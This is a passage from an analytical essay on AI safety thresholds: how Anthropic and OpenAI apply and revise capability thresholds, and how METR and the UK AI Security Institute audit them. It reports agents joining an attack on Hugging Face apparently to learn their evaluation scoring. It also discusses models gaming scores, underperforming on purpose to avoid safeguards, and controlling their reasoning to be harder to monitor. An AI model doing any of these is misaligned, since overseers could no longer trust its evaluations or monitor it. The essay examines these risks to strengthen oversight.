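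In September, Anthropic gave two reasons for the same decision about Mythos 5.1: it saw no sustained doubling caused by AI, and the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones. Requiring a sustained change makes sense, since one good month could be luck. But Anthropic would have to state in advance how many months count as sustained, or it could wait for one more month each time.

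METR's view that the risk was low also weakens the charge that Anthropic hid a danger. The dispute is about whether a company should honour a warning threshold when it believes nothing dangerous has happened yet. Mowshowitz thinks it should, because companies in a hurry to release a model will always find reasons why a result does not count.

### A threshold that OpenAI declared crossed

OpenAI went the other way with its highest threshold for hacking. Under its framework, as OpenAI explains, a model is "Critical" if it can do either of these things:

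- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and exploit them without human help;
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

In August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI stated that it could not rule out this level. Astra then became the first model the company classified as Critical, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

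The definition contains no numeric cut-off, so OpenAI could have argued that "many" systems meant more than Astra had broken into. An outside test, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, would have given that argument some support. It compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on attacks against real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
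| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

A company determined to avoid the label could have pointed to the last row.

In December, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, published its own test, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which used a simulated company network. Security specialists had reviewed the network, and nobody had deliberately planted a way to break in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The institute concluded in an accompanying blog post, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that the results support the Critical rating for both models.

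Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that during the test the safeguards were off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore cannot show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company. It is still good evidence about whether the model meets the threshold, because the threshold concerns the model's ability, though with no defenders the network was easier to break into than a well-protected real one.

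This case is evidence against the idea that companies always find a reason to stay under their thresholds. But OpenAI still released the model after strengthening its safeguards, and a Critical rating may even impress some customers. The case therefore doesn't show how a company would behave if crossing a threshold meant cancelling a release.

### Why companies revise their thresholds

Models have improved so quickly that many tests no longer distinguish between them. Anthropic's best tests of research tasks are saturated, which made the company less sure of its "low" rating for automated research, according to the August blog post. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the outside group METR, also finds that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. Companies therefore have to replace tests regularly,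 even if they are not trying to make their models look safer.

In the February 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic also changed how it uses the results, relying less on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2* of the online summary. Outsiders will find such an assessment harder to dispute than a cut-off, which is also true of the general principles that would replace numeric criteria under the Norwegian proposal.

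Anthropic says in its explanation of the revision that the policy pushed it to develop stronger safeguards. The company had also hoped that, by the time models became this capable, the world would clearly see the dangers and governments would help coordinate safeguards that one company would struggle to provide alone. It admits that only some parts of the plan worked as hoped. A company may have good reason to change a commitment it finds it cannot meet alone, but people who relied on that commitment still lose some protection.

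Commercial pressure is also a plausible explanation, since a company can lose sales if a threshold delays a release, but the timing of the changes is poor evidence of it. Anthropic narrowed the definition of CB-2 in the same half-year that it found the judgement on Mythos 5 much less clear than earlier ones. A company under pressure might do this, but an honest one might too, because people often notice that a definition is vague only when a case comes close to it.

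The direction of the changes is more informative. A company that was only trying to pass would make thresholds harder to cross and drop the tests on which its models look dangerous. Anthropic's changes go in both directions. The narrower definition makes CB-2 harder to cross, but the company wants to drop a DNA test that gave reassuring results. It also raised its estimate of the risk that a misaligned model (one that acts against its developers' intentions) causes a catastrophe from "very low" to "low". These changes are too few to show a bias in either direction.

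Mowshowitz expects a company to change a threshold, or find some other way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. But he also expects companies to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, and he thinks most of their decisions so far have been good. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax a rule, since otherwise they would never dare to write a strict one. But he thinks they relax rules too easily, especially when a model is about to cross the threshold.

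### Models that look for the scoring

Unlike an oil platform, an AI model may try to find out how analysts calculate its risk. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, apparently in large part to learn how an evaluation would score them.

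A score can mislead even if everyone at the company is honest. A model with information about how a test is scored could get a high mark without the ability the test is meant to measure. It could also underperform on purpose, for example to avoid safeguards. Anthropic's monitoring found no deliberate underperformance by Mythos 5.1. But the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which the company takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

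### What outsiders could check

Outside reviewers can compare a company's public statements with its private evidence, as METR did with the factor of two. The terms of access determine how much reviewers can tell the public, and these terms have varied even between METR's reviews of Anthropic.

| Review in 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and 10 business days of access to the model | could review and edit it |
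| Misalignment, October | the internal risk report only | could veto or redact it |
| AI research, November | the private report and extensive non-public data | could redact non-public information |

METR (2026) did the September review without pay. This removes one incentive that the auditors in Gujarat had, but the company still decided what METR could see. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) stated in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that their conclusions had not changed during Anthropic's review. They expected different terms in future.

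The November review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had much better access. It discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep other AI developers from learning things that could speed up their work. This is a legitimate reason, and METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the redacted evidence.

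A review can also show that a company reached the right conclusion without adequate grounds. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low. METR would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's original report alone, but it also relied on its own later tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

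If companies published their cut-offs before testing, readers could check whether a company changed its cut-off after seeing the results. For example, Anthropic could announce in advance who the graders are and that it will treat the CB-2 threshold as crossed if they rate any plan 6 out of 10 or higher for feasibility. A borderline result would still require judgement, but a company that overrode its rule would have to explain its reasons publicly.

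A dated record of every change to a test, cut-off or definition, with the reason for it, would let readers check whether the changes tend to favour one direction. The record should include tests that the company classified as inconclusive, so that readers could see whether the company discounts alarming results more often than reassuring ones. When a company replaces a test, it could score an older model on both versions, as Anthropic did with the virology questions.

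Publishing cut-offs creates a risk that offshore regulators do not face. Models learn from text on the internet, so a future model might learn which score triggers stricter safeguards. A company could instead give the cut-offs to a regulator before testing and publish them with the decision. Readers could still check that the cut-offs had not changed, and the tested model would have had less chance to learn them.
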